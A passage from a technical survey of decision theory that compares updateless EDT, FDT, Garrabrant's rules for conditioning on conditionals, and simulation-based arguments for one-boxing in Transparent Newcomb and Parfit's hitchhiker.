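where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic stands for the agent's initial credences (its initial degrees of belief), iu for its initial utilities and CS for the proposition that the agent acts in accordance with the strategy. If ic(w : CS) is the initial probability of w conditional on CS, the result is an evidential theory, and it is updateless EDT applied to a whole life of decisions. There is a causal version as well. The draft calls the view committal decision theory, and the paper that Meacham (2010) published calls it cohesive.

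According to Meacham, one advantage of such a rule is that an agent who used it to choose among decision rules would choose that same rule. An EDT agent that expects to face Transparent Newcomb and compares comprehensive strategies finds that agents who one-box whatever they see will do better than agents who follow EDT. An agent that already follows the strategy that is best by its initial credences has no such reason to want a different rule.

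The obvious complaint is that reasonable agents act on what they believe now. Meacham replies that this is hard to state without assuming the answer. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the complaint presupposes the standard theory. If it means following the best strategy, an agent who does so is already reasonable. But a defender of the standard theory can make the same reply, so it favours neither side.

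Meacham also acknowledges that the rule has two counterintuitive consequences. First, an agent who can see the million should still one-box. Second, an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the local bar without drinking should go, even though he would probably drink if he went. Going and not drinking is his best strategy, and the formula evaluates a strategy by how well it would turn out if the agent kept to it, regardless of how likely he is to do so.

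In Meacham's own statement of the transparent problem, the best policy is to one-box whatever the agent sees, rather than the conformist policy. Meacham's predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, which leaves the contents of the conformist's box undetermined. Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty in that case, so the conformist gets $1,000, while an agent that always one-boxes nearly always gets the million. The evidential version of the rule therefore requires an agent to leave the thousand even when it sees that the other box is empty, and so to get nothing. This is harder to accept than leaving the thousand beside a million, but it follows from the same formula once the predictor's forecast depends on how the agent would respond to an empty box.

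It is also unclear how far back the initial credences go. Meacham suggests that they might be the agent's first credences, the credences it ought to have with no evidence, or those of an ideal subject in its position. In the calculation for the four policies, the agent ignores only what it sees in the box and still takes the description of the problem as given. If it also had to ignore its knowledge of which predictor it has met, the result would depend on how likely it originally thought such predictors were, compared with demons who reward two-boxers.

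### Dropping the observation as well as choosing a policy

Updateless EDT differs from EDT in two ways. The agent chooses a policy instead of an action, and it doesn't condition on what it sees. MacDermott and colleagues show that an agent needs both changes to act as it would ideally have committed to acting beforehand.

Suppose the agent makes only the first change. It compares policies but still conditions on having seen a full box, so it maximises E[U | π, Obs = full]. With a 1% error rate, both policies that one-box on full are worth $1,000,000 given that the box is full, and both that two-box on full are worth $1,001,000. The agent therefore two-boxes, as an EDT agent does. With a perfect predictor, the box has zero probability of being full if the policy two-boxes on full, so calculating that policy's expected utility still involves dividing by zero, and the result is undefined.

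If the agent makes only the second change, it chooses an action by E[U | D = d]. On the even prior with a 1% error rate, one-boxing is worth about $664,000 and two-boxing about $21,000. The agent therefore one-boxes whether the box is full or empty, because the calculation ignores what it sees. One-boxing on empty is a mistake, though in Transparent Newcomb it costs only $10 on average. An agent that made every decision this way could never act on any information.

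MacDermott and colleagues prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection" for this reason. They add that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy after updating gives a different result from choosing an action after updating.

They then classify decision theories by whether the agent updates on its observation and how it calculates expected utility. The agent can calculate expected utility by conditioning, by intervening in a model of physical causes, or by intervening in a *logical-causal* model, where changing what a program returns changes it everywhere the program runs. The combinations give six theories. The table shows what each recommends in Newcomb's original problem, in front of a full box in Transparent Newcomb, and in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code.

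| Theory | Quantity maximised | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E[U given D, Obs] | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | E[U given do(D), Obs] | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U given do(D), Obs], logical-causal | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U given policy] | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
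| Updateless CDT | E[U given do(policy)] | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | E[U given do(policy)], logical-causal | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

In Transparent Newcomb, all three theories that update on the observation recommend two-boxing, and all three that do not update recommend one-boxing. Whether a theory uses evidential or causal reasoning makes no difference there. It matters in the twin's dilemma, where the agents observe nothing before choosing, so updating is irrelevant. An updateless CDT agent defects because changing its own policy has no physical effect on its twin's.

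### FDT in front of a full box

An FDT agent reaches the same verdict as an updateless EDT agent by intervention. It varies its decision function's output on the input "full" and lets the prediction change along with it. It uses its observation only to pick which output to vary. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the odd result that the agent, while looking at a full box, imagines that the box would probably be empty if it two-boxed. In that imagined case, the agent would see an empty box and so would never act on the function's output for "full".

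Let q be the agent's probability that it would two-box on seeing an empty box. With a 1% error rate, its two options come to

one-box on full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

two-box on full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

Setting q to 1 or 0 gives the four totals in the earlier table. One-boxing is better for every value of q.

Yudkowsky and Soares's printed calculation contains two slips. They give the second total as "$110,00 + q · $990", where the first figure should be $10,010. They also include the condition OBS = full in the quantity the agent maximises, although their calculation does not use it and their general definition of FDT has no such condition. An agent that followed this formula literally would condition on the full box, compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, and take both boxes, as MacDermott and colleagues' updateful FDT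 recommends.

An updateless EDT agent compares policies using its probabilities from before it looked, when the box could have been full or empty, so it doesn't have to imagine that the full box in front of it is empty. This avoids the part of Schwarz's objection about what the box would have held if the decision function had a different output. Schwarz can still ask why an agent that can see the million should use those earlier probabilities.

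Updateless EDT also requires less knowledge than FDT. An FDT agent needs to know how changing a function's output would change everything that depends on it, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that learning this from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They mention an evidential form of FDT, in which the agent conditions on its function's output, but they have no definition of probability conditional on a false mathematical statement. An updateless EDT agent that is still unsure of its policy can treat having each policy as an ordinary uncertain event. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on problems, such as the smoking lesion, that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

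## Conditioning on "this action, if that observation"

In Dai's original theory, the agent selects one response to one observation, without updating on what it sees or comparing whole policies. In an evidential version, an agent in front of a full box could compare its expected winnings given that it one-boxes if the box is full with its expected winnings given that it two-boxes if the box is full, using the probabilities it had before it looked. *Conditioning on Conditionals* (Garrabrant, 2017) points out that it isn't obvious what this means, because "it one-boxes if the box is full" is not an ordinary event.

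### Why the conditional is not an ordinary event

Garrabrant's agent has a prior P over combinations of an observation, an action and a utility. An event is a set of these combinations. To condition on an event, the agent discards every combination outside the set and rescales the probabilities of the rest so they add up to 1.

An EDT agent conditions on the event that it sees o and does a. An updateless agent can't condition on that event, because doing so would assume it has seen o. It wants to suppose only that it does a *if* it sees o. But suppose o is seeing a full box. A combination of box contents and action in which the box is empty includes only what the agent did with an empty box, not what it would have done with a full one, so we can't tell whether the combination belongs in the set where the agent does a if it sees o.

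The nearest ordinary event is the *material conditional* "if o, then a", which is false only when the agent sees o and doesn't do a. Suppose there are two observations and two actions, and all four pairs are equally likely. The probability of a1 given o1 is then 1/2, but the material conditional "if o1, then a1" holds in three of the four pairs, so its probability is 3/4. David Lewis proved in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, no proposition's probability equals the conditional probability under every prior an agent might hold.

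### Three ways to stay close to the prior

Garrabrant therefore looks for a new probability distribution, Q, instead of an event. Q should make a certain given o, and otherwise differ from P as little as possible. The measure of difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

For each outcome i, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by P. It is zero if the distributions are identical, and large if Q assigns very little probability to an outcome that is likely under P. It is infinite if Q assigns zero probability to an outcome that is possible under P. Swapping the order usually changes the value, because D(Q‖P) weights the average by Q.

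There are three natural ways to define Q:

1. Minimise D(Q‖P) while requiring Q(a | o) = 1.
2. Minimise D(P‖Q) while requiring Q(a | o) = x, then let x approach 1.
3. Minimise D(P‖Q) while requiring Q(o and not a) = x, then let x approach 0.

The last two need a limit because D(P‖Q) is infinite for every Q that rules out a combination the prior allowed, so no such Q is closer than any other. For an ordinary event, all three methods reduce to normal conditioning. For a conditional they disagree, as Garrabrant shows with the four equally likely pairs. Here the agent supposes that it does a1 if it sees o1:

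| Pair | Prior | Methods 1 and 3 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and a1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| o1 and a2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| o2 and a1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| o2 and a2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Total chance of o1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Methods 1 and 3 split the lost quarter evenly among the three surviving pairs, which is the same as conditioning on the material conditional. Method 2 moves the whole quarter to the pair with the same observation, so the chance of o1 stays at 1/2. With natural logarithms, D(Q‖P) is 0.288 for the even split and 0.347 for the distribution that keeps o1 at 1/2, so method 1 gives the even split. For method 2 with x = 0.99, D(P‖Q) is 0.807 if the chance of o1 stays at 1/2 and 0.866 if it falls to 1/3, so method 2 keeps it at 1/2.

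From here on, the *material-conditional rule* means conditioning on the material conditional, and the *conditional-probability rule* means method 2. Garrabrant prefers the conditional-probability rule. In the example, the action and the observation are independent, so choosing an action shouldn't change the chance of o1. Garrabrant also thinks method 1 minimises the divergence in the wrong direction, since the distribution being varied is usually the second argument.

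Epistemologists face the same choice when they ask how to respond to being told "if A, then B". In Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, a soldier thinks she is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two of them in Red Territory. A radio message tells her that if she is in Red Territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Second Company's area. Minimising D(Q‖P) lowers her probability of being in Red Territory from 0.5 to about 0.467, which seems odd, because the message doesn't seem to be about whether she is there. Minimising D(P‖Q) leaves it at 0.5. In *Learning From Conditionals*, Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) defend D(P‖Q), arguing that it selects the new beliefs with the highest expected accuracy, calculated using the old beliefs, if accuracy is measured by a logarithmic score.

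That supports Garrabrant's choice of direction. But Eva and colleagues don't apply the conditional-probability rule when the message is certain. If Judy learns that being in Red Territory guarantees being in the Second Company's area, they say, she has learned that one of the four areas is ruled out, and her probability of being in Red Territory should drop to 1/3. Their method therefore jumps from 1/2 to 1/3 as the message goes from almost certain to certain, while Garrabrant's limit stays at 1/2. The drop is reasonable for someone who has received a report, since the report rules out one of the ways to be in Red Territory. It is harder to justify for an agent who is deciding what to do and has received no report about its action.

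### Transparent Newcomb under the two rules

Garrabrant does not put numbers on Transparent Newcomb, but a simple example shows how far apart the rules are. Suppose the predictor has a 1% error rate, and the agent always two-boxes on seeing an empty box. Its prior gives even odds to one-boxing and two-boxing on seeing a full one. Three combinations are then possible:

- full and one-boxing, with probability 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495
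- full and two-boxing, with probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005
- empty and two-boxing, with probability 0.5

The conditional-probability rule keeps the chance of a full box at 0.5 whichever response the agent considers:

one-box if full: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500

two-box if full: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

So the agent takes both boxes. It would do so with any other prior that gave all three combinations some probability. Under this rule, the value of doing a on seeing o is

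P(o) × E[U | a, o] + P(not o) × E[U | not o]

and only E[U | a, o] depends on the action. That is the quantity an EDT agent maximises. An agent that follows the conditional-probability rule never updates on the box, yet it always makes the choice it would have made if it had updated.

It also behaves much like a CDT agent. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* contrasts conditioning with *imaging*, the kind of supposition CDT uses. Learning that you own a Rolex is evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer. Imaging on an action leaves the probability of a state unchanged if the agent is certain that the action does not causally affect that state. The conditional-probability rule is stricter, because it holds the chance of the observation fixed whatever the agent believes about causes.

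Under the material-conditional rule, the agent removes one combination and rescales the other two:

one-box if full: (0.495 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000) / 0.995 ≈ $497,990

two-box if full: (0.005 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000) / 0.505 ≈ $10,901

This agent leaves the thousand, as an updateless EDT agent would. Its figure for two-boxing is close to the $11,000 that updateless EDT gives, but its figure for one-boxing is only about half of $990,010. When the agent supposes that it one-boxes on full, it discards the rare cases where it sees the million and two-boxes. It keeps all the cases where the box is empty, nearly always because the predictor foresaw two-boxing. The chance of a full box therefore falls slightly, from 50% to 49.7%. One-boxing has the higher figure only because supposing that the agent two-boxes on full discards nearly all the full boxes.

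With a perfect predictor, the prior probability of seeing a full box and two-boxing is zero. The material-conditional rule still works. Supposing one-boxing on full rules out nothing and is worth $500,500, while supposing two-boxing on full leaves only empty boxes and is worth $1,000. The conditional-probability rule fails where EDT does. It has to put half of the probability on two-boxing in front of a full box, but the prior doesn't specify what utility would follow. Taking that utility from the payoffs in the problem's description would make the agent take both boxes.

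### An action favoured for being unlikely

The material-conditional rule may look like the better of the two, since it recommends one-boxing and has no trouble with ruled-out observations. But it also makes irrelevant actions matter. Suppose an agent has a 1/2 chance of seeing o, which is bad news. The outcome is worth 0 if it sees o and 100 if it doesn't, and nothing it does makes any difference. On seeing o, it does a1 nine times in ten and a2 otherwise. The rule gives

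if o, then a1: (0.5 × 100) / 0.95 ≈ 52.6

if o, then a2: (0.5 × 100) / 0.55 ≈ 90.9

Both actions should be worth 50, and the conditional-probability rule gives them that value. The material-conditional rule favours a2 merely because the agent seldom does it. Conditioning on "a2 if o" discards the 45% of cases in which the agent sees o and does a1, all of which are bad. If the agent came to expect a2 for this reason, a1 would become the unlikely action and the rule would favour a1 instead.

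When the observation is good news, the bias is reversed. *The Happy Dance Problem*, a follow-up that draws mainly on Garrabrant's ideas, describes an agent with a 1/2 chance of receiving $1,000. If it gets the money, it can do a happy dance, but the embarrassment is as bad as losing $100. Its prior probability of dancing, given that it gets the money, is 4/5. Under the material-conditional rule, dancing is worth $400 and not dancing about $167, so the agent dances. It treats refusing to dance as evidence that there will be no money, although dancing has no effect on whether it gets the money. Under the conditional-probability rule, dancing is worth $450 and not dancing $500.

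A commenter objects that the prior is unreasonable because an updateless agent should know it won't dance. But giving the agent accurate beliefs about itself doesn't solve the problem. If it is certain that it would dance, the material-conditional rule values dancing at $450 and not dancing at $0, because supposing that it doesn't dance leaves only cases without money. If it is certain that it wouldn't dance, the rule values dancing at $0 and not dancing at $500. In both cases, the agent does what it expected to do. It could pick the better of the two priors, but that requires more than conditioning on the one it has.

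### What the prior leaves out

*The Happy Dance Problem* attributes the trouble to the prior. A distribution over observations, actions and outcomes doesn't contain enough information to distinguish Transparent Newcomb from a problem like the happy dance.

The example with the 1% error rate shows this exactly. If a fair coin replaced the predictor in deciding whether the box is full, and the agent happened to one-box in front of 99% of full boxes, the three combinations would have the same probabilities as before (0.495, 0.005 and 0.5) and the same payoffs. But an updateless EDT agent would take both boxes in the coin problem and leave the thousand in the predictor problem. Any rule that uses only these probabilities and payoffs, however it measures distance from this prior, must select the same action in both problems, so it will differ from updateless EDT in one of them. The conditional-probability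 rule differs in the predictor problem, and the material-conditional rule differs in the coin problem.

*The Happy Dance Problem* adds the missing facts as "observation counterfactuals", propositions about what the agent's code would do on a given input. They are true or false even if the agent never receives that input. "The agent would one-box on seeing a full box" is then an ordinary event. It is independent of the box's contents in the coin case but correlated with them in the predictor case, because the predictor checks what the code would do. In the example, conditioning on this event raises the chance of a full box to 99% and gives $990,010, while conditioning on its opposite gives $11,000. The corresponding whole policies give the same totals.

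Eva and colleagues argue similarly when they defend the material conditional. In one example, Sarah hears that if it rains tomorrow, she and her sister can't have drinks at their hotel. Conditioning on the material conditional alone makes rain less likely, which is absurd. They reply that Sarah also learns that something, such as a wedding party indoors, would prevent the drinks if it rained. This further claim is true or false whether or not it rains, and is independent of the weather. When she conditions on both, her probability of rain doesn't change.

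In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build such propositions into the agent's own language. The symbol π* stands for the agent's policy, and on observing o the agent takes the action with the highest

E[u | π*(o) = a]

where u is utility and the expectation uses the prior. Someone who already knew the policy would find π*(o) = a either trivially true or contradictory. An agent that hasn't yet worked out its policy can treat it as an uncertain proposition meaning roughly "I do a". This is their version of UDT1, which they prefer to UDT1.1 because no realistic agent could compute its entire policy in one go. The cost is that the agent may fail to coordinate with itself, which is why Dai moved to UDT1.1.

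Adding these propositions makes the conditional easy to handle, but the agent still needs to know how they correlate with everything else. *The Happy Dance Problem* concedes that where these beliefs come from is almost as mysterious as before. This isn't a serious objection for Transparent Newcomb, since Drescher's rule and the error rate determine how the agent's response to a full box correlates with the box's contents. It matters more in problems where nobody has told the agent how its dispositions affect what it sees.

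### Conditioning for all instances at once

Garrabrant already noted that the conditional-probability rule "seems bad for situations like transparent Newcomb", because an agent that follows it believes it can never change the chance of what it observes. The suggested fix is to apply the rule to every instance of the agent at once, including both the predictor's model of the agent and the agent in front of the real box. Each instance keeps the chance of its own observation fixed but can change the chance of what the other sees.

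Suppose the predictor always shows its model of the agent a full box, and fills the real box wrongly 1% of the time. If the model and the real agent both one-box when they see a full box, the real box is full 99% of the time, and the agent expects $990,010. If they both two-box when they see a full box, the agent expects $11,000. The agent therefore one-boxes when it sees a full box.

A later theorem helps explain why dividing the agent this way matters. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, calls an event controllable if an agent can both ensure it and prevent it, and observable if the agent can carry out every policy that depends on whether it happens. Apart from a degenerate case, no event is both controllable and observable for the same agent. In the perfect case of Transparent Newcomb, an agent choosing among the four policies can ensure or prevent a full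 box, so in this strict sense it can't observe whether the box is full. For example, it can't get what an always-two-boxing agent gets if the box is full and what an always-one-boxing agent gets if it is empty, because an always-two-boxing agent never sees a full box and an always-one-boxing agent never sees an empty one. When the agent is split into two instances, the model's response can control the box that the real agent observes.

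Garrabrant nevertheless finds the remedy unsatisfying, because the agent has to know in advance where all its copies are. That is a strong requirement, and it isn't always clear what counts as a copy. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker may be good at reading faces without running anything like a model of the hitchhiker. If there is no copy, the hitchhiker following the rule doesn't pay. Yet a driver who reads faces with 99% accuracy is just as likely to leave a non-payer in the desert as one who runs a perfect copy and misjudges the result 1% of the time.

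## Treating the observation as an input or a possible simulation

An agent that would take both boxes if it saw a full one never finds the million, yet a perfect predictor has to know how that agent would respond to a full box. There are two related explanations of how this is possible. On the input view, the predictor only needs to know what the agent's decision procedure returns when given the input "full". On the simulation view, the predictor runs a model of the agent in front of an imaginary full box, and an agent that sees a full box may be that model. On both views, seeing a full box does not prove that the real box is full.

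### The hitchhiker who never pays

*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a LessWrong essay by Chris Leong, starts from Parfit's hitchhiker with a driver who never errs. The driver needs to know whether the hitchhiker would pay once in town, and takes only people who would. If the hitchhiker never pays, supposing that this hitchhiker is in town contradicts the description of the problem. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including both "the hitchhiker pays" and "the hitchhiker doesn't pay", so the driver has nothing definite to predict.

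A small chance of error removes the contradiction. Suppose the driver draws a random number from 1 to 10,000, takes every hitchhiker to town if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. If the number is 120, we can still imagine that it was 1 and that the hitchhiker reached town and refused to pay. Leong doesn't want to define the perfect case this way, because an agent may reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from one that errs very rarely. Having the hitchhiker commit to not paying "in this impossible situation" doesn't help either, because all contradictory situations are logically equivalent and the commitment wouldn't pick out the one in town.

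Leong's solution keeps what the hitchhiker observes separate from the world the observations describe. It has four parts:

1. *World models with holes* list facts about the world but leave out how the hitchhiker decides. There are three: the hitchhiker is in the desert at the start, in town after the driver predicted payment, or still in the desert after the driver predicted non-payment.
2. *Observation sequences* record what the hitchhiker has observed, such as "desert, then town". They include the rules of the problem, as if an oracle had told the hitchhiker what they are.
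3. A fixed procedure turns each observation sequence into a label, which is the number of the matching world model. "Desert, then town" becomes 2.
4. A decision algorithm takes a label and returns an action.

Putting the never-paying algorithm into the hole in world 2 produces a contradiction. But the label 2 is only a number, so the algorithm can still take it as input and return "don't pay". A hitchhiker who always pays can be in town without contradiction, so the driver first uses that case to find what a hitchhiker in town would observe. To predict what the never-paying hitchhiker would do, the driver then gives the label for those observations to the never-paying algorithm, gets "don't pay", and leaves that hitchhiker in the desert.

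Leong holds that it is meaningless to ask what an agent does in an impossible situation, but meaningful to ask what it does given an impossible input. An agent that receives such an input knows that its model of the world rules the input out, but the model could be wrong.

Impossible inputs are easy to construct for a simple program. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a tit-for-tat program cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, so it can never defect 100 times in a row against an opponent that always cooperates. If someone gives it a false record of such a game, it will cooperate, because the record shows that the opponent cooperated last.

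An agent that never sees a full box still has a response to one, just as a program that doubles numbers gives 14 for 7 even if nobody ever runs it on 7. A predictor could work out that output by reading the code. The objection that a function nobody calls returns nothing confuses a run of the program with the program itself. A person may not have a definite response to every possible sight, but the problem already assumes one by making the predictor perfect.

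After rereading Dai's description of updateless decision theory, Leong realised that the theory already used a very similar construction. Its policies cover even inputs that an agent following the policy could never receive. The construction explains how an always-two-boxing agent can have a response to "full" and how the predictor can be right about it. Choosing the best response still requires a rule for comparing policies, such as updateless EDT.

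### Whether an agent can tell that its situation is possible

Leong's essay suggests in passing that an agent's situation must be possible if the agent is in it. Vladimir Nesov replied in the comments that the agent cannot infer this. A predictor may reason about an agent in an impossible situation, and unless something in the situation reveals that it is impossible, the agent will reason just as it would in a possible one. If it always concludes that its situation is possible, it will be wrong in the impossible ones. Such mistakes can matter because what happens in the real world may depend on what the predictor finds. In Transparent Newcomb, an agent might reason that the million must be there because it can see it, and that it may as well take both boxes. If the predictor finds that the agent would reason this way, it leaves the real box empty.

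Leong answered that this was an informal description of the same technique. They still disagreed about how to describe the technique. Leong argued that impossible situations are all logically equivalent, so an agent responding to the situations themselves could have only one response to all of them, while an agent responding to descriptions of them can respond differently to different descriptions. Nesov thought it misleading to call a question meaningless and then provide a way to answer it.

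Nesov preferred to remove every instance of the agent from the world, including the one the predictor considers, and then put each possible action in its place. No contradiction arises, because the agent that would have determined the action is no longer there. Leong objected that if a real hitchhiker never reaches town, this approach doesn't identify what fact about the hitchhiker makes it a non-payer. Treating the observation as an input does identify such a fact, because any real agent does something when it receives an input, even if it only crashes.

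The input view seems to answer that question better, but Nesov's original point holds on both accounts. An agent's reasoning about a full box can affect the real world even if the full box exists only in a predictor's calculation. It doesn't follow that a person looking at a million dollars should doubt that the money is there. A hypothetical person in a calculation need not have any experiences, and the person looking at the money may be confident that they do have them. Justifying that doubt requires the further claim that the predictor's model has experiences of its own.

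### Which assumption to relax

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, another essay by Leong, points out that if the predictor is perfect, an agent that sees the million is certain to one-box. Taken literally, the problem allows only one choice, so it is trivial to ask which is best. To make it a real decision, Leong erased the information about what the agent will do, and so also had to erase the fact that the box is full. Both one-boxing and two-boxing agents then fit the description, and the one-boxing agents do better.

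Leong later decided that erasing the full box was a misleading description of this step, which is easier to justify as weakening an assumption. Instead of assuming that the agent really sees a full box, we can assume that either it does or the predictor simulates it doing so. A two-boxer then fits the description, because the predictor simulates it in front of a full box and leaves the real one empty. There is no mathematical reason to relax this assumption rather than the assumption that the predictor is perfect. According to Leong, "social convention" determines which changes leave us with the same problem.

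A commenter replied that two-boxing was consistent, and wrote a small Haskell program to show it. Such a program could work like the world program in Dai's theory. It would run the agent's function on "full", get "two-box", and leave the box empty. It would then run the function on "empty", and the agent would earn $1,000. There is no contradiction in this, even though the agent's function returns "two-box" on "full".

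Leong accepted that the program was correct but said someone still had to argue that it represented the problem. People usually say that the agent sees a full box, not that the agent or a simulation of it does. The commenter agreed and concluded that Leong was only justifying an approach people already used. That approach seems less arbitrary than the word "convention" suggests, because anyone who states Drescher's rule has already allowed that an agent can have a response to "full" without facing a full box.

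A commenter on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* doubted that the agent's choice is trivial even before anything is erased. Suppose a perfect predictor serves a guest only dishes it predicts the guest will eat. Although a guest who is served pudding can infer that they will eat it, a guest who dislikes pudding should be disposed to refuse it, because that disposition prevents the predictor from serving it. The same commenter thought the idea of an input was problematic, because an agent can also predict its own action through its own reasoning. For example, an agent might do the opposite of anything it proves it will do. If its proofs are sound, it never finds such a proof, so its policy rules out a state of its own mind rather than an observation.

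### The agent as the predictor's model

An FDT agent doesn't need to know whether it is in front of the real box. Yudkowsky and Soares say it regards its current thoughts as the decision procedure it runs on seeing a full box, which is accurate wherever the procedure is running. On the simulation view, the agent instead assigns a probability to being the predictor's model, which allows EDT to give two-boxing a value.

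Suppose a perfect predictor runs one model of the agent and always shows it a full box. The real agent sees a full box only if the model one-boxes. An agent that sees a full box could then be any of the following:

- the model of an agent that one-boxes on full
- the real agent, if it one-boxes on full
- the model of an agent that two-boxes on full

If the four policies are equally likely and each occasion on which an agent sees a full box gets equal weight, "I see a full box and take both" has a probability of 1/3 instead of zero. An agent that finds itself doing this learns that it is the predictor's model.

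Now suppose the agent wants the real agent to win as much as possible and knows that it would two-box on seeing an empty box. EDT gives

E[real agent's winnings | one-box, full] = $1,000,000

E[real agent's winnings | two-box, full] = $1,000

Whether the agent is the model or the real agent, one-boxing gets the real agent the million. If it two-boxes, it must be the model, so the predictor leaves the real box empty and the real agent gets the thousand. The agent should therefore one-box. The figure of 1/3 doesn't matter as long as the agent gives some probability to being the model of a two-boxer.

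The same recommendation holds if the predictor sometimes errs. Suppose the model is accurate but the predictor fills the real box wrongly 1% of the time. The model always sees a full box. The real agent sees one with probability 0.99 if it one-boxes on full and 0.01 if it two-boxes on full. Weighting the occasions accordingly gives

one-box: (1 × $990,010 + 0.99 × $1,000,000) / 1.99 ≈ $994,980

two-box: (1 × $11,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000) / 1.01 ≈ $20,802

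An EDT agent that is sure it is real takes both boxes if there is any chance of error. If there is no chance of error, it cannot evaluate taking both boxes. An EDT agent that thinks it may be the model one-boxes in both cases.

Scott Aaronson described the simulation argument in 2005, and Radford Neal did so in 2006, both for the original problem with an opaque box. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works it out in more detail and concludes that even a CDT agent should one-box. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be real or simulated. If it is real, one-boxing loses $1,000. If it is simulated, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million. The expected gain from one-boxing is

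0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

however accurate the predictor is. EDT also favours one-boxing, by $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy.

In the perfect transparent case, a CDT agent that expects to one-box if it sees a full box and would two-box if it saw an empty one gains $499,000 by one-boxing. The figure is slightly lower because the real agent still gets $1,000 if the model two-boxes.

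Neal assumes that the agent's choice isn't evidence about whether the agent is real. This is reasonable when the box is opaque, but when the box is transparent and the predictor is perfect, two-boxing in front of a full box shows that the agent is the model.

### What the argument assumes

Neal's argument requires the model to have a point of view. To support this, Neal relies on functionalism, the view that whether something is conscious depends on how it works, not what it is made of. Someone who thinks a simulation could reason without experiencing anything can reject the argument, because they know they have experiences and so know they are not the model. Even a functionalist may be unsure whether two identical runs of a program are two conscious beings or one, and Neal leaves this question open.

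The agent must also be unable to tell whether it is real or simulated. Neal thinks quantum physics rules out a perfect simulation of a person, because nobody can copy an exact physical state without disturbing it. A simulation could still be close enough to have nearly the same thoughts as the person, though for some people it might often make a different choice than they would. An agent that was a program in a sealed digital environment would be easy to copy exactly.

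Finally, the model has to care what the real agent wins. Neal thinks it would be bizarre if it didn't, since its thoughts are nearly identical to the real agent's and it is never sure that it isn't the real agent. If it cared only about itself, Neal says, it should choose as if it were real, because nothing it does as a simulation affects its own fate. With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, this advice leads to division by zero again, since no real agent two-boxes in front of a full box. A selfish EDT agent could instead allow for being either real or the model. It would then expect $500,000 from one-boxing, because it has an even chance of being real, and nothing from two-boxing. But avoiding the bad news that it is the model would be its only reason for giving up the $1,000, and that is a weak reason.

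Leong objects that a predictor may not need a model of this kind. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* suggests that it could work out the agent's choice by high-level reasoning. Leong later added that a predictor that runs a simulation may need to include only the parts of the mind that make the decision. It could even simulate something with the opposite goals that always picks the option it likes least. This would make the same choice as the agent, but someone looking at a full box has no reason to think they might be such a simulation.

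A commenter replied that there is no sharp line between a person and a simulation, since one could replace a brain's neurons one at a time, move the result into software, and then gradually replace the running software with proofs about what it would do. Leong accepted that some simulations might count as the agent, but not that all do. The objection requires only that some do not, because Drescher's rule specifies what the predictor gets right, not how. For example, the driver who reads the hitchhiker's face may not be simulating anyone who could wonder whether they are real.

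In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that perhaps an agent should treat anything that will act exactly as it does as an exact copy of itself, even if that thing is only a prediction. The argument would then no longer depend on how the predictor works. But it would be harder to say what the agent is uncertain about, since a prediction made by reading a face isn't obviously something the agent could be.

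### Beliefs that recover the best prior policy

Cooper and colleagues ask when a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about where it might be could justify the best prior policy, by which they mean the policy an updateless EDT agent would choose.

They illustrate the idea with a predictor that is 75% accurate and tosses a coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation one-boxes. On heads, it fills the box at random. The agent might be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. *Generalised thirding* assigns each position a probability in proportion to how often the agent should expect it to occur. Here, each gets 1/3, and a CDT agent expects to gain about $332,667 by one-boxing. If the agent instead keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and splits it evenly between the two tails positions, its chance of being simulated is 1/4 and the expected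 gain is $249,250, so it still one-boxes.

In the general case, several parts of the world may depend on the agent's policy, each in its own way. A policy is *compatible* with CDT if an agent that expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it. Cooper and colleagues prove the following:

- If each dependence works as though something sampled the agent's action a fixed number of times and responded to the results, the agent can treat the samples as simulations. With generalised thirding, the best prior policy is compatible.
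- If the dependences are only continuous, meaning that small changes in policy never cause sudden jumps, simulations can approximate them as closely as one likes. Some sequence of compatible policies in the approximations approaches the best prior policies of the original problem.
- If the dependences are differentiable (they have a well-defined slope everywhere), suitable beliefs make the best prior policy compatible even without a model based on simulations. The agent gives more weight to being something that responds more strongly to its policy.

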